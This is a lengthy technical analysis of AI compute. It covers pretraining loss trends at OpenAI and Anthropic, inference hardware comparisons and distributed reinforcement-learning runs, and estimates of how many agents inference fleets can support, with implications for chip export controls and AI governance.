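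The LessWrong user gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, favours the first explanation. In gw's account, OpenAI tried and failed for two years to scale up pretraining while accumulating chips and research ideas. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, described a model code-named Spud, from around March 2026, as two years of research coming to fruition at once. gw argues that OpenAI could then use its accumulated compute, and that the five or six months between Spud and the base model of GPT-6.2 Astra left enough time for another very large run, which usually takes three or four months. gw considers this the strongest explanation so far and thinks METR was wrong to leave it out.

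GPT-4.5 gives this account some support. Mowshowitz notes that its loss was similar to that of GPT-5.5, a much later model. So OpenAI could already train a considerably better base model in early 2025, but it later built reasoning models on smaller bases that were cheaper to run. The flat stretch before 2026 therefore came partly from a choice about which models to release.

Changes in the training data could also have lowered the loss. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models with every combination of public methods and public text collections from 2019 to 2025. At 10^19 FLOP, six years of better data cut the compute needed for a given score 12-fold, while better model designs and training methods cut it 3.7-fold. The two effects were mostly independent, so together they cut it about 44-fold.

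All of these improvements were public, so any developer could have used them. But Patel and Han's runs were about ten million times smaller than 10^26 FLOP, and they expect careful selection of text to matter less for large models, which can also learn from mediocre text. They also think the 3.7-fold figure understates the value of work on model design. Much of that work makes very large runs possible by keeping training stable or fitting it into the chips' memory, and tests on small models don't measure this benefit.

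OpenAI's test text comes from its own codebase, so a base model trained on more code would predict it better without necessarily being better at anything else. OpenAI acknowledges that the amount of test text is small. It also changed how it splits text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, which may distort comparisons with the oldest models. Toby Ord worries that the shape of the whole curve is a product of the measurement, though Mowshowitz doubts this. Small differences in any company's loss also call for caution because, according to Kaplan, a developer can make the loss look worse without harming the finished model, for instance by changing how training winds down.

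AI may have helped improve pretraining. The best outside evidence is about Anthropic. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that the company's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, and that most of the speed-up probably came from AI help with the research. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and much of it could plausibly be read in several ways.

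The blogger nostalgebraist suggests a simpler explanation in the running thread *nostalgebraist's Shortform*. OpenAI's scores on the capability index began to rise about twice as fast in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models, and Anthropic's did the same in late 2025. Nobody attributes OpenAI's acceleration to AI coding assistants, which were too weak at the time. Anthropic's might also be the effect of large-scale reinforcement learning, which arrived there later. If so, METR found more evidence that capability can rise quickly without better pretraining. This explanation doesn't account for the fall in OpenAI's loss, because reinforcement learning hardly affects loss.

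### Faster pretraining without faster capability gains

If better base models were the main source of progress, scores on capability tests should also have accelerated in 2026. METR found no such break, either in the Epoch index or in its own. OpenAI gained 22 index points between GPT-4o and o3 with almost no change in loss, and about 27 between o3 and GPT-6.2 Astra, while its loss fell by 0.141. The last clear acceleration came earlier. By the calculation of Epoch AI, the best score on its index has risen almost twice as fast since April 2024 as in the two years before, which roughly matches the arrival of reasoning models. (o1 came out five months after that date, so either the estimate is a little early or something else contributed.)

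Three METR researchers proposed an explanation on 5 December, in a note that had less review than METR's usual reports. They think models also differ in how well they use additional output tokens. The capability indices let a model write as much as it needs, so a model that learns to use long reasoning well can score much higher with the same loss. OpenAI may have improved mostly in this way in 2024 and 2025, and mostly through better base models in 2026. Total progress could then stay steady while its source changed. The hypothesis is untested, but it fits the table above and the previous section's evidence on longer reasoning.

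Anthropic's loss shows a weaker version of OpenAI's pattern. It fell from 0.279 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025 to 0.250 for Mythos Preview in April 2026, and then to 0.225 for the best unreleased model in November. The second decline was about 1.7 times as fast as the first. In an update summarised by Techkoll, METR also finds the change less clear than at OpenAI, partly because Anthropic's loss had kept falling before 2026.

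### Pretraining, large clusters and total compute

People arguing about the chip controls often conflate three claims: that pretraining matters, that it needs a very large cluster, and that total compute matters. A developer can fall short on one but not the others, so each claim should be assessed separately.

Pretraining does matter. GPT-4.5 beat GPT-4o without reasoning training, and among Anthropic's strongest recent models, lower loss has gone with higher scores:

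| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 | 0.250 | 169.9 |
| Fable 5.1 | 0.248 | 174.6 |
| Opus 5.5 | 0.243 | 177.4 |
| Fable 5.2 | 0.237 | 179.4 |
| Internal model, November 2026 | 0.225 | 186.3 |

The pattern is not proof, because Anthropic improved the later stages of training at the same time. Fable 5.1 scored 4.7 points higher than Fable 5 with almost the same loss, a larger gain than its base model could plausibly explain. But Anthropic's plans also suggest that pretraining still matters. When the company wanted to slow down in November 2026, it did so by postponing the pretraining of its next frontier model by at least six weeks.

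Reinforcement learning can partly substitute for pretraining. Kaplan expects that if companies agreed to limit pretraining alone, they would use smaller, cheaper base models with much more reinforcement learning. A developer that lacks the chips for a very large pretraining run could do the same, but for the reasons given in the previous sections, it would probably need more rollouts and longer answers to make up for a weak base model.

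The case that pretraining needs a very large cluster has become much weaker. A few tens of thousands of H100s, and in many cases far fewer, would have been enough to train most of the Claude models of 2026, including some at the frontier. A developer with Anthropic's methods therefore did not need a cluster of 100,000 chips to reach the frontier, though one with worse methods would need more compute for the same result.

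Training the best model at any given time may still require a very large cluster. If Nesov is right about Fable 5, training it took the equivalent of about 95,000 H100s running for three months. He guesses that the model Anthropic has postponed to January will take 1.5 × 10^27 FLOP, five times as much as Fable 5. The evidence is compatible with a few large runs producing the best models and many smaller runs coming close, helped by what their developers learned from the large ones.

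Frontier capability still appears to depend on large amounts of total compute. Kaplan, who argues that training compute is a poor measure of a model, also calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. According to 机器之心, this is because experiments, synthetic training text and reinforcement learning all require a great deal of it. Such research produced the better algorithms that let Anthropic stay below 10^26 FLOP, so the final run was small partly because of large spending on research. In 2024, final training runs accounted for less than a tenth of OpenAI's spending on research compute.

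Kaplan works at a company with plenty of chips, and neither his judgement nor the spending figures show how much worse a company would do with half as many. Rich companies may use compute to solve problems that a poorer one would solve by thinking harder. The disclosures show that limiting a developer's largest cluster would have a different effect from limiting its total stock of chips. Anthropic could have trained most of its 2026 models under a cap of about 32,000 H100s per cluster. If the same cap had applied to all its chips, it would have had to use those 32,000 for training, the experiments behind it and every customer's requests.

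## Do reinforcement learning and inference need the same hardware as pretraining?

Pretraining needs thousands of fast chips with very fast links between them. Inference can run on slower chips in many separate places, as long as each group of chips is large enough to hold the model. Reinforcement learning combines the two kinds of work, so a developer can update the model in one cluster and generate most of the rollouts elsewhere.

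### Why pretraining chips work in step

In pretraining, the chips must combine their corrections to the parameters after every batch of text before any of them can continue. For a model with 100 billion parameters, one set of corrections in 16-bit numbers is 200 GB. Sending it takes 4 seconds over a 400-gigabit link, the kind that connects servers in an AI cluster, and about 27 minutes over a 1-gigabit internet connection. If the arithmetic for each batch takes 20 seconds, chips on the slow connection are idle almost 99% of the time.

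A real cluster divides the exchange among many links and overlaps it with arithmetic, but every chip still waits for the slowest one. *INTELLECT-3* (Senghaas, Obeid and colleagues, 2025) describes how the American company Prime Intellect ran a cluster of 512 Nvidia H200 chips. Its engineers tested the links before every run, and when performance dropped, an automated search looked for servers with faulty parts.

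Distance matters less than the speed of the connection. Nvidia trained a 340-billion-parameter model, Nemotron-4, across two data centres about 1,000 kilometres apart, at over 96% of the speed it had measured in a single data centre. It had about 1,500 chips at each site, so the result may not apply to many small groups of chips. Google trained its Gemini model "across multiple sites, and multiple clusters within those sites", according to a company executive quoted in *multicluster training*, a page of online technical notes.

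Some methods allow pretraining over slow connections. In one of them, DiLoCo, each site trains by itself for many steps before the sites combine their results. *INTELLECT-2* (Jaghouar, Mattern and colleagues, 2025) states that such methods can cut communication up to a hundredfold, but that communication becomes the bottleneck again as models grow.

### How a chip reads a prompt and writes an answer

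Inference has two phases. In the first, the model processes the prompt. All of the prompt's tokens are available from the start, so the chip can work on them in parallel. It stores some intermediate results for each token, called the key-value cache, to avoid processing the token again. This phase keeps the chip's processors busy, so its speed depends mainly on how fast the chip does arithmetic.

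The model then writes the answer one token at a time, because each token depends on the ones before it. For every new token, the chip fetches the active parameters and the whole cache from memory. It performs only two operations with each parameter, so its processors spend most of their time waiting for data. The speed of this phase therefore depends mainly on memory bandwidth, the amount of data the memory delivers each second. ChinaTalk estimates that chips typically use about 10% of their arithmetic capacity in this phase, compared with 30–50% in training.

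These are the published specifications of the H100 and of the H20, the slower chip that Nvidia made for China:

| | H100 | H20 |
|---|---|---|
| Operations per second, 8-bit numbers | 1.98 × 10^15 | 2.96 × 10^14 |
| Memory | 80 GB | 96 GB |
| Memory bandwidth | 3.4 TB/s | 4.0 TB/s |

A model with 30 billion parameters, all active and stored as 8-bit numbers, takes up 30 GB and needs 6 × 10^10 operations per token. Dividing each chip's arithmetic speed by the operations per token gives the maximum speed at which it could read a prompt, about 33,000 tokens a second for the H100 and 4,900 for the H20. To write one token, the chip must fetch all 30 GB from memory, so its maximum speed for a single answer is its memory bandwidth divided by 30 GB, which is 113 tokens a second for the H100 and 133 for the H20.

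With a 10,000-token prompt and a 10,000-token answer, the H100 would need at least 88 seconds and the H20 77, because generating the answer takes nearly all of the time. With a 100,000-token prompt and a 1,000-token answer, the H100 would need 12 seconds and the H20 28. The H20 therefore suits models that reason at length about short questions, but is a poor choice for models that read long texts and answer briefly.

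### What batching changes

A company that serves many users generates many answers at once, which is called batching. The chip fetches the parameters once and uses them to write the next token of each answer in the batch. If the cache took no space, the H20 would reach its arithmetic limit at about 37 simultaneous answers and the H100 at about 290. Between those two points, adding more answers would increase total output only on the H100.

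But the cache takes up memory, and it grows with every token of context. Suppose it takes 100 KB per token, an invented but realistic figure. A conversation of 1,000 tokens then needs 0.1 GB, and one of 20,000 tokens needs 2 GB. After loading the model, the H100 has 50 GB left, enough for 25 of the long conversations, while the H20 has 66 GB, enough for 33. The table gives each chip's maximum output when it handles as many conversations as fit in its memory.

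| Work | H100 (tokens per second) | H20 (tokens per second) |
|---|---|---|
| Reading a prompt | 33,000 | 4,900 |
| Writing one answer | 113 | 133 |
| Writing many answers, 1,000 tokens of context each | 21,000 | 4,900 |
| Writing many answers, 20,000 tokens of context each | 1,060 | 1,380 |
| The same, with a cache 90% smaller | 10,600 | 4,900 |

These are upper limits that leave out some of the arithmetic for long texts and all software delays. They still explain the common claim that the H20 is 20% faster than the H100 at inference, made for example by IFP, an American think tank that wanted to stop the H20's export. That figure is about right for a single answer, and the H20's lead is somewhat larger for many long ones. The H100 is several times faster at reading prompts or serving many short conversations.

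The last row of the table shows how the comparison can change without new chips. DeepSeek's multi-head latent attention compresses the cache by over 90%, according to ChinaTalk. In this example, the compression raises the H20's output more than threefold and the H100's tenfold. China can then serve more users with its existing chips, though the H100, which it cannot buy, benefits more. For very long texts, the cache becomes the bottleneck again and the H20 regains its advantage.

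Older chips also stay useful longer for generating text than for training. According to ChinaTalk, chips' arithmetic speed triples every two years, while their memory bandwidth grows only 1.6-fold. ChinaTalk suggests that a chip one generation old might provide 60–70% of the inference performance of a current one. Some companies use quite different hardware for inference. According to *SWE-1.7* (Pan, Baronio and colleagues, 2026), the American company Cognition offers its coding model at 1,000 tokens a second on Cerebras chips, which have very fast memory built in.

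### Models too large for one chip

The best open-weight models are far larger than the one in the example. Kimi K2.5 has 1.04 trillion parameters. It uses only 32 billion of them for each token, but all of them must be in memory because the next token may need others. Stored as 8-bit numbers, they would fill 13 H100s and leave no room for a cache. The newer Kimi K3, with 2.8 trillion parameters, would need 18 H100s even with 4-bit numbers.

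Chips that run a model together have to exchange intermediate results while they generate each token. If a model has 60 layers and the chips exchange data at every layer, a 10-millisecond delay between two sites adds 0.6 seconds to every token. A developer can avoid most of this delay by placing the first half of the layers at one site and the rest at the other, so that data crosses once in each direction per token. Jaghouar and colleagues suggest a similar arrangement for running large models on consumer chips. Even then, each token takes at least 20 milliseconds, so data transfer alone adds more than three minutes to a 10,000-token answer.

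Serving a model efficiently takes more chips than are needed to hold it in memory. DeepSeek reported that the smallest unit for serving V3, a 671-billion-parameter model, was 32 H800s for processing prompts and 320 for generating answers. With the parameters spread over so many chips, each chip holds only a few of them and can apply them to many users' tokens at once. An inference fleet can therefore consist of many separate units, but for the largest models each unit is a small cluster with fast links. The H20 has the same fast links to neighbouring chips as the H100, so it can form such units too.

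### Separating rollouts from updates

Reinforcement learning rollouts are ordinary inference, and one rollout doesn't depend on any other, so separate sites can generate them. The weight update, like pretraining, needs synchronized chips.

The hardware that trains the model sends far more data to the hardware that generates rollouts than it receives back. Each step of INTELLECT-3's training used 4,096 rollouts, 16 for each of 256 problems. At 10,000 tokens each and four bytes per token, those rollouts are about 160 MB of text. The updated model has 106 billion parameters and takes up 212 GB in 16-bit numbers, over a thousand times as much.

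The simplest schedule wastes a lot of chip time, because the update has to wait for the last rollout. Suppose 15 of 16 rollouts take 10 minutes and one takes an hour. Then the slots that run them are busy, on average, for only 22% of the hour. The *Pistis Technical Report* (2026) describes the same bottleneck and how asynchronous training avoids it. Some chips generate rollouts while others update the model, and a new rollout starts as soon as one finishes.

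For INTELLECT-3, Prime Intellect used 16 servers for updates and 44 for rollouts, with eight H200s in each. Most of the hardware was therefore generating rollouts, the work for which fast arithmetic matters least. By the rules of thumb from the first section, generating rollouts takes a third as many operations as learning from them. If the run used every rollout, each generating chip did about an eighth as much arithmetic as each training chip.

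A developer can also use the same inference chips for customers and for training. The *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a single inference system that serves customers, runs tests and generates rollouts. *AReaL-DTE* (2026) mentions another system, ROSE, that borrows customer-serving chips when training needs more rollouts.

### What outdated rollouts cost

In asynchronous training, a slightly older version of the model generates the rollouts that the current version learns from. The algorithm corrects for this by weighting each token by the ratio of its new probability to its old one, so a token that went from 10% to 20% counts double. As the versions diverge, some ratios become extreme and can ruin the run. INTELLECT-3's algorithm ignores tokens with a ratio below 0.5 or above 5, so old rollouts are partly wasted even when training remains stable.

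A modest delay between generating rollouts and training on them seems to do little harm. Jaghouar and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on rollouts up to four steps old and saw about the same progress as with fresh ones. In *ECHO-2*, Song, Chen and colleagues (2026) found that an 8-billion-parameter model learned well with rollouts up to six steps old, but its training broke down at eleven. Both experiments used small models, and larger ones may tolerate less delay.

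Some kinds of training need more recently generated text. *Train High, Ship Low* (2026) notes that distillation from a teacher model, which DeepSeek used in the last stage of training V4, tolerates little delay. DeepSeek therefore probably had less to gain from using distant chips in that stage.

Song and colleagues give a formula for the rollout capacity that keeps the training chips busy:

rollouts per second ≥ κR / (κT − B)

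Suppose a training step uses 2,000 rollouts and takes 100 seconds, and the chips that generate rollouts have to pause for 150 seconds each time they receive new parameters. Without the pauses, they would need to generate 20 rollouts per second. If the developer sends new parameters every five steps, they need to generate about 29 per second, and if it sends them every two steps, they need to generate 80. If it sends them after every step, no number of chips is enough, because sending takes longer than the step itself. A developer with slow connections therefore has to accept rollouts generated with older parameters or use more chips to generate rollouts.

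### Sending out new parameters

The other option is to reduce B. Ruan, Luo and colleagues calculated in *AuroraRL* (2026) that sending an 8-billion-parameter model takes 1.3 seconds over a 100-gigabit connection and 128 seconds over a 1-gigabit one. Generating a batch of rollouts took about 45 seconds, so on the slower connection the chips would spend most of their time waiting.

Most parameters in the copy used for rollouts don't change from one training step to the next. In the models that Ruan and colleagues measured, about 1–3% of parameters changed per step. *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL* (2026) attributes this to small updates combined with 16-bit numbers. Near 0.02, for example, the usual 16-bit format can only represent values about 0.00012 apart. If each step moves a parameter by 0.000001, it takes about 120 steps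 in the same direction to reach the next value. The training chips keep a more precise copy, which preserves these small changes.

The developer then needs to send only the parameters that changed, and the receiving chips can reconstruct the model exactly. For the 8-billion-parameter model, this made each transfer 79 times smaller, which would cut the transfer time from 128 seconds to less than two. In *SparseRL-Sync*, Hu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) use a simplified cost model to estimate a hundredfold reduction when 99% of parameters stay the same. They add that within a well-connected cluster, sending the parameters usually takes only a small share of the total time anyway.

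### Runs across several sites

INTELLECT-2, which Prime Intellect trained in spring 2025, was the first large test of these ideas outside a single data centre. Volunteers contributed different kinds of chips to generate rollouts, while a trusted cluster updated the model. Each new version was 62 GB and took 14 minutes to reach all the volunteers, so the run used rollouts at least two steps old. Because volunteers might cheat by running a smaller model, each rollout came with a mathematical fingerprint, which the company could check far faster than it could generate the rollout itself.

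INTELLECT-2's training run used about 4.5 times as much compute for inference as for updates. By the usual rules of thumb for compute per token, the volunteers would have generated 13 or 14 tokens for each token that the cluster trained on, partly because the run discarded problems on which every attempt had the same score. The model's accuracy rose from 76.6% to 78.8% on AIME 2024, but only from 64.8% to 64.9% on AIME 2025. Its base model, QwQ-32B, had already undergone extensive reinforcement learning, so INTELLECT-2 is better evidence that the system worked than that it could produce a much stronger model.

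| Run | Parameters | Where the rollouts ran | Reported result |
|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-2, May 2025 | 32 billion | Volunteers' chips around the world | AIME 2024: 76.6% to 78.8% |
| INTELLECT-3, December 2025 | 106 billion | Same cluster as the updates | AIME 2024: 90.8% |
| ECHO-2, February 2026 | 4–32 billion | Distributed chips over long-distance connections | Similar quality to centralised training |
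| AuroraRL, February 2026 | 4–14 billion | Up to four regions on several continents | Speed within 9% of an ideal single data centre |
| Composer 2, March 2026 | 1.04 trillion | Clusters in the US and Europe | Cursor's own test: 36.0 to 61.3 |

Prime Intellect went back to a single cluster for INTELLECT-3, although its software could have used several. The 2026 research runs show that the method works over ordinary connections, but only with small models.

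Composer 2 is much stronger evidence, because it is a commercial model with over a trillion parameters. Cursor built it from Kimi K2.5 and, according to the *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026), used GPUs in three regions. After each training step, the training cluster uploaded a few gigabytes of changes to ordinary cloud storage, and the inference clusters downloaded them. Over a 1-gigabit-per-second connection, 5 GB would take 40 seconds, while the whole model at 8 bits per parameter would take more than two hours.

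The inference clusters had no direct connection to the training cluster, and training continued through several outages of the inference service. Each inference cluster had to hold the full model, which few volunteers could do at home. Composer 2 scored close to GPT-5.4, which scored 63.9 on the same test. Part of Composer 2's gain over Kimi K2.5 came from further pretraining on code, so the gain doesn't measure what the distributed stage added.

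Separate sites can save money. Ruan and colleagues found one provider that charged $39 an hour for 16 H100s with fast links and $31 for the same chips without fast links. In their tests, rented chips on ordinary connections produced 1.2 to 1.6 times as many tokens per dollar as a reserved cluster with fast links.

### Long tasks and mismatched chips

Long agent tasks make asynchronous training harder. INTELLECT-3's training run took about 25 minutes per step and discarded any rollout that spanned more than eight versions of the model, so it would have discarded any that took much more than three hours and 20 minutes. A developer that wants to train on day-long tasks has to accept text from older versions of the model, update the model less often or find a way to learn from unfinished attempts.

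One partial solution is to replace the parameters mid-rollout, so that at least the later tokens come from a recent version. Both Cursor and Prime Intellect do this. Without it, each of INTELLECT-3's steps would have taken more than twice as long. The Laguna developers instead made rollouts wait for each update and used fast links between the training and inference chips to keep the wait short.

Agents also spend time waiting for their tools, such as when a program compiles or tests run. The inference chip can work on other rollouts in the meantime, but it must keep the waiting agent's cache in memory or recompute it later. The tools run on ordinary processors. Cursor's system can manage hundreds of thousands of separate virtual computers in one cluster, and its training run used four regions to run them. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a similar system that lets the developer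 expand training, inference and the environments where tools run independently of one another.

Mixing different kinds of chips can also worsen the mismatch in token probabilities that lowered the ceiling in Khatri and colleagues' experiments, because the chips may round numbers differently. Senghaas and colleagues warn that such a mismatch can crash a run after several days. In models like Kimi K2.5, a small difference can send a token to a different set of parameters, so Cursor recorded which set the inference chips had used and made the training chips use mostly the same ones. Cursor's training also diverged after about a hundred steps when it used a faster, less exact method of division. Developers can manage these mismatches, as INTELLECT-2 did with volunteers' hardware, but a fleet with chips from several manufacturers would take more engineering than a uniform one.

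### How large a cluster reinforcement learning still needs

Pretraining a frontier model still requires one large cluster, or a few large ones with fast connections. Reinforcement learning updates need the same kind of cluster, but its size depends on how much of the compute goes into updates. If a developer uses 10^26 FLOP for reinforcement learning and trains on every rollout, updates take three quarters of that compute. They would occupy about 24,000 H100s for three months at the speed the chips reach in pretraining, compared with about 32,000 for a pretraining run of 10^26 FLOP. If the developer discards as many rollouts as INTELLECT-2 did, the updates need fewer than 6,000 chips.

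The remaining chips can be elsewhere, and many can be types that would be inefficient for pretraining. Cognition's *Introducing SWE-2* (2026) reports that further reinforcement learning improved Kimi K3 by 5–6 points on many tests, even though the model had already undergone a lot of it. Like Cursor, Cognition started from another company's model, so it skipped pretraining, the stage that most needs a large cluster.

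This makes scattered chips more valuable than they were when pretraining was the main route to better models. ChinaTalk quotes an Alibaba Cloud researcher who observed that many of China's supposed 10,000-chip clusters are collections of unconnected chips. Those chips are poorly suited to pretraining, but they can serve users and generate rollouts wherever fast links connect enough of them to hold a copy of the model.

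## What does a large inference fleet buy that a small one does not?

A small inference fleet can run a strong model on a few tasks, but a large one can also serve millions of customers, generate rollouts for the next model quickly and run many AI research agents at once. These uses compete for the same chips, and even a company with more customers than it can easily serve may keep most of its chips for research.

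### How developers divide their compute

Anthropic is such a company. According to *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Downing, 2026), Anthropic spent $8.9 billion on compute in the first half of 2026. Most of that went to research and development, which includes training. The company estimated that less than a third (under $3 billion) went to serving Claude's customers.

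In September 2026 Anthropic also began to publish how it divides the research part, in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026) reports the company's own estimates for a single week, 13–20 July, when about 6% of R&D compute went to safety work and about 12% to research driven by AI. If R&D took two thirds of all compute, those are about 4% and 8% of the total. Anthropic wants other developers to report the same numbers because it considers compute "among the most verifiable inputs" to AI research, as quoted in Wheatley's *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development* (2026).

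Older figures come from stock market filings and press reports, which Epoch AI has collected for several companies.

| Developer and period | R&D compute | Compute for customers | Customers' share |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | $5 billion | $1.8 billion | 26% |
| Anthropic, 2025 | $4.1 billion | $2.7 billion | 40% |
| MiniMax, first nine months of 2025 | $142 million | $38 million | 21% |
| Z.ai, first half of 2025 | $183 million | $9 million | 5% |

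The Anthropic row is the least certain because it rests on a press report of the company's projections, and Epoch AI worked out the cost of serving customers from the reported profit margin. OpenAI's customer figure comes from press reports that Epoch AI used, and its R&D figure comes from Denain and Wu. Final training runs took about 7% of OpenAI's combined compute spending on R&D and customers that year. In 2025, OpenAI divided its compute roughly evenly between the two, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026).

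The customers' share understates how much inference these companies do, because rollouts, synthetic training text, tests and research agents count as R&D.

Josh You, in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, puts the company's spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up from $433 million in all of 2023. OpenAI's spending has grown threefold a year. Epoch AI estimates that at the end of 2025 OpenAI used the equivalent of 1.7 million H100s, Google DeepMind 1.6 million, Anthropic 1.2 million, Meta's frontier laboratory 1 million and SpaceXAI 600,000. The order of the first two is uncertain because DeepMind's figure could be anywhere from 1 million to 2.5 million.

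### Are the leading laboratories short of chips for customers?

Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) notes that by May 2026, Anthropic was reducing customers' quotas at peak hours and encouraging them to use Claude at other times. Anthropic has also rented capacity from SpaceX. It could have served more people by doing less research, so it evidently thought many of its chips were worth more in research, even when customers were waiting.

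Epoch AI also considered whether the world was running short of inference capacity. It imagined the open-weight model Kimi K2.6 running on all 3.4 million of Nvidia's GB200 and GB300 chips, which made up about 40% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. The chips could generate 20 billion tokens a second with prompts of 8,000 tokens, but only 500 million a second with prompts of 128,000 tokens, which are more typical of long agent sessions.

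Epoch AI estimated what demand would be if all software engineers who use AI daily used it as heavily as staff at Meta or Apple. They would need between 200 million and 4 billion output tokens a second. Chips could meet that easily if the prompts were short, but perhaps not if they were long. Epoch AI also found that the number of tokens people use was growing about tenfold a year, while capacity was growing 3.4-fold. At those rates, demand triples relative to supply each year. If demand started at the top of the range, it would exceed even the short-prompt capacity in about 18 months.

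These numbers are rough because nobody outside the companies knows how large the models behind current demand are, and some of the growth in tokens may come from cheap, small models. If capacity runs short, Epoch AI expects prices for the largest models to rise and ordinary users to move to smaller ones. Those smaller models would soon be as good as today's best, so people would not necessarily end up with worse AI than they have now.

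### How many agents a fleet can run

DeepSeek reported in early 2025 that a server with eight H800 chips running its V3 and R1 models generated about 14,800 tokens a second. That is about 1,850 tokens a second per chip, enough for 37 agents that each generate 50 tokens a second. At that rate, 1,000 chips could run 37,000 agents, and 100,000 chips could run 3.7 million.

The calculation assumes that all the chips generate answers all the time, but processing the prompts also takes chips, and agents generate less when they have to wait for their tools. It also assumes that DeepSeek's rate holds when each agent gets 50 tokens a second. Faster generation requires smaller batches, which reduce a chip's total output, so the true number could be considerably lower.

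Model size matters at least as much. A model that used ten times as many parameters per token as V3 would need ten times the arithmetic, so 1,000 chips would run only about 3,700 agents and 100,000 chips about 370,000. Long prompts can reduce these numbers further. The table compares DeepSeek's rate with Epoch AI's estimate for Kimi K2.6 on newer chips, again at 50 tokens a second per agent. Epoch AI's estimate includes prompt processing.

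| Model and chips | Prompt length (tokens) | Agents on 1,000 chips | Agents on 100,000 chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3 and R1, H800 | varied | 37,000 | 3.7 million |
| Kimi K2.6, GB200 and GB300 | 8,000 | 120,000 | 12 million |
| Kimi K2.6, GB200 and GB300 | 25,000 | 35,000 | 3.5 million |
| Kimi K2.6, GB200 and GB300 | 128,000 | 2,900 | 290,000 |

The last row is probably too low for real agents. Epoch AI assumes each request is new, so the chips reprocess all 128,000 tokens for every 1,000 they generate. An agent that keeps its cache between steps avoids most of that processing.

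It is harder to estimate how much work these agents could do. In October 2025, Epoch AI based an estimate on METR tests in which GPT-5 typically wrote 100,000 to 1 million tokens on a software task that takes a person an hour. At that rate, a person's eight-hour day equals 0.8–8 million tokens. An agent that writes 50 tokens a second around the clock produces 4.3 million tokens a day, which equals half a day to five days of a person's work. If DeepSeek's models needed as many tokens as GPT-5, the agents on 1,000 chips would do as much of this kind of work as 20,000 to 200,000 people.

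Epoch AI combined this method with one based on the speed of human thought and estimated that OpenAI's inference fleet could do the work of about 7 million people, with a 90% confidence interval from 400,000 to around 300 million. The estimate covers only tasks that the models can already do, and many jobs include tasks that the models can't do with any amount of compute.

### One project or a million customers

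Three servers with eight H100s each could hold Kimi K3, one of the largest open-weight models. Renting them would cost about $42,000 a month at the price Ruan and colleagues found for H100s with fast links. Even at a tenth of DeepSeek's rate per chip, the servers could run about 90 agents at once. That may well be enough for one harmful project, such as breaking into a particular company or designing a weapon, if the model is capable enough.

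Restrictions on large fleets do little to prevent this. Two dozen chips are a tiny order in a market of millions, and someone who wants to run a model for a month can look for spare capacity almost anywhere, because the leading laboratories don't control most of that market. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used 10–15% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, and that the five best-supplied laboratories together probably used less than half.

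Serving the public takes a large fleet. At DeepSeek's rate, 1,000 H800s could write about 16 million answers of 10,000 tokens each in a day. ChatGPT was sending roughly 4 billion messages a day in autumn 2025, according to Epoch AI. If each message had required 10,000 tokens from a model of V3's size, OpenAI would have needed 250,000 H800s running continuously, and more for peak hours.

Reinforcement learning benefits from a large fleet too. Generating 11 trillion rollout tokens, enough for V3's reinforcement learning to match its pretraining compute, would take 1,000 chips 69 days and 100,000 chips less than 17 hours. In practice the larger fleet could not finish so quickly, because the model has to learn from each batch of rollouts before it generates many more. But its owner could try several versions of the training at once or give the agents much longer tasks, while a developer with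 1,000 chips could do only one run at a time.

### Ord's two kinds of inference

In an October 2025 report for GovAI, Toby Ord considers what happens to AI governance if developers put most of their additional compute into inference. He says the effect depends on whether they run the finished model for longer on each customer's task or use long reasoning inside the laboratory to produce material for training the next model.

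In the first case, the pretrained models improve slowly and most progress comes from longer reasoning, so a given number of chips can run fewer copies of each new model. Ord calculates that if a model needs 100 times as much inference per task as an equally good model, its developer can use it on only 1% as many tasks. The 3.7 million agents in the earlier example would do the work of 37,000.

In an earlier version of the work, Ord uses a rule of thumb that counts each tenfold increase in inference as 0.7 of a tenfold increase in pretraining, so ten times the inference is worth about five times the pretraining. To match ten times the pretraining, a developer needs about 27 times the inference, and at that level 100,000 chips can run only about 140,000 of the original agents. A model with more pretraining also usually takes more compute to run, because developers usually make it larger. If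 they increase parameters and text in equal proportion, ten times the pretraining compute produces a model about three times as large, and the same chips could run 1.2 million copies of it.

Ord expects this to soften the effect of the first AI systems that match human workers. If those systems were cheap to run, their developers could deploy them at once, make large profits and buy chips to run more copies. If they needed a great deal of inference, they might cost more than the people they could replace, and governments and safety researchers could study them before they changed the economy. Epoch AI estimates that an hour of debugging by a software engineer costs $50–100, and that the same work by GPT-5 costs $1–10. If GPT-5 used 100 times as many tokens, the work would cost $100–1,000.

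Expensive inference also makes stolen weights less valuable. Ord first argued that a thief saves only the cost of training, which falls by a factor of about four each year for a model of a given level as algorithms and chips improve. The GovAI version says only that the value falls "somewhat", and it adds an exception for thieves with only a few tasks in mind, such as getting information about chemical or biological weapons. They can afford a lot of inference for each task, so more models become good enough for their purposes.

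The distinction between a few tasks and many also helps reconcile two of Ord's conclusions about controlling compute. Because many companies can supply inference, Ord expects monitoring of data centres, identity checks on cloud customers and chip export controls to become less effective at limiting the spread of AI. But Ord also writes that if performance comes from inference, it matters less who has the weights and more who gets inference compute. Controls are unlikely to stop someone who needs a few dozen chips, but a country that wants to give millions of workers a slow, expensive model needs more chips than it would for a cheap one.

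Ord suggests that laws based on training compute could add a second, lower threshold for models that have learned to reason at length, or require tests of what a model can do with plenty of inference. A second threshold would complicate the rules, and the tests would have to allow for later improvements in how inference is used.

In the second case, developers use the extra inference to improve the model itself through training. The simplest method is to have a reasoning model write many proofs and programs, keep the ones that pass a check, and pretrain the next model on them. If a shortage of good text was holding back pretraining, this data would let it grow again, and large training runs would remain as important as before.

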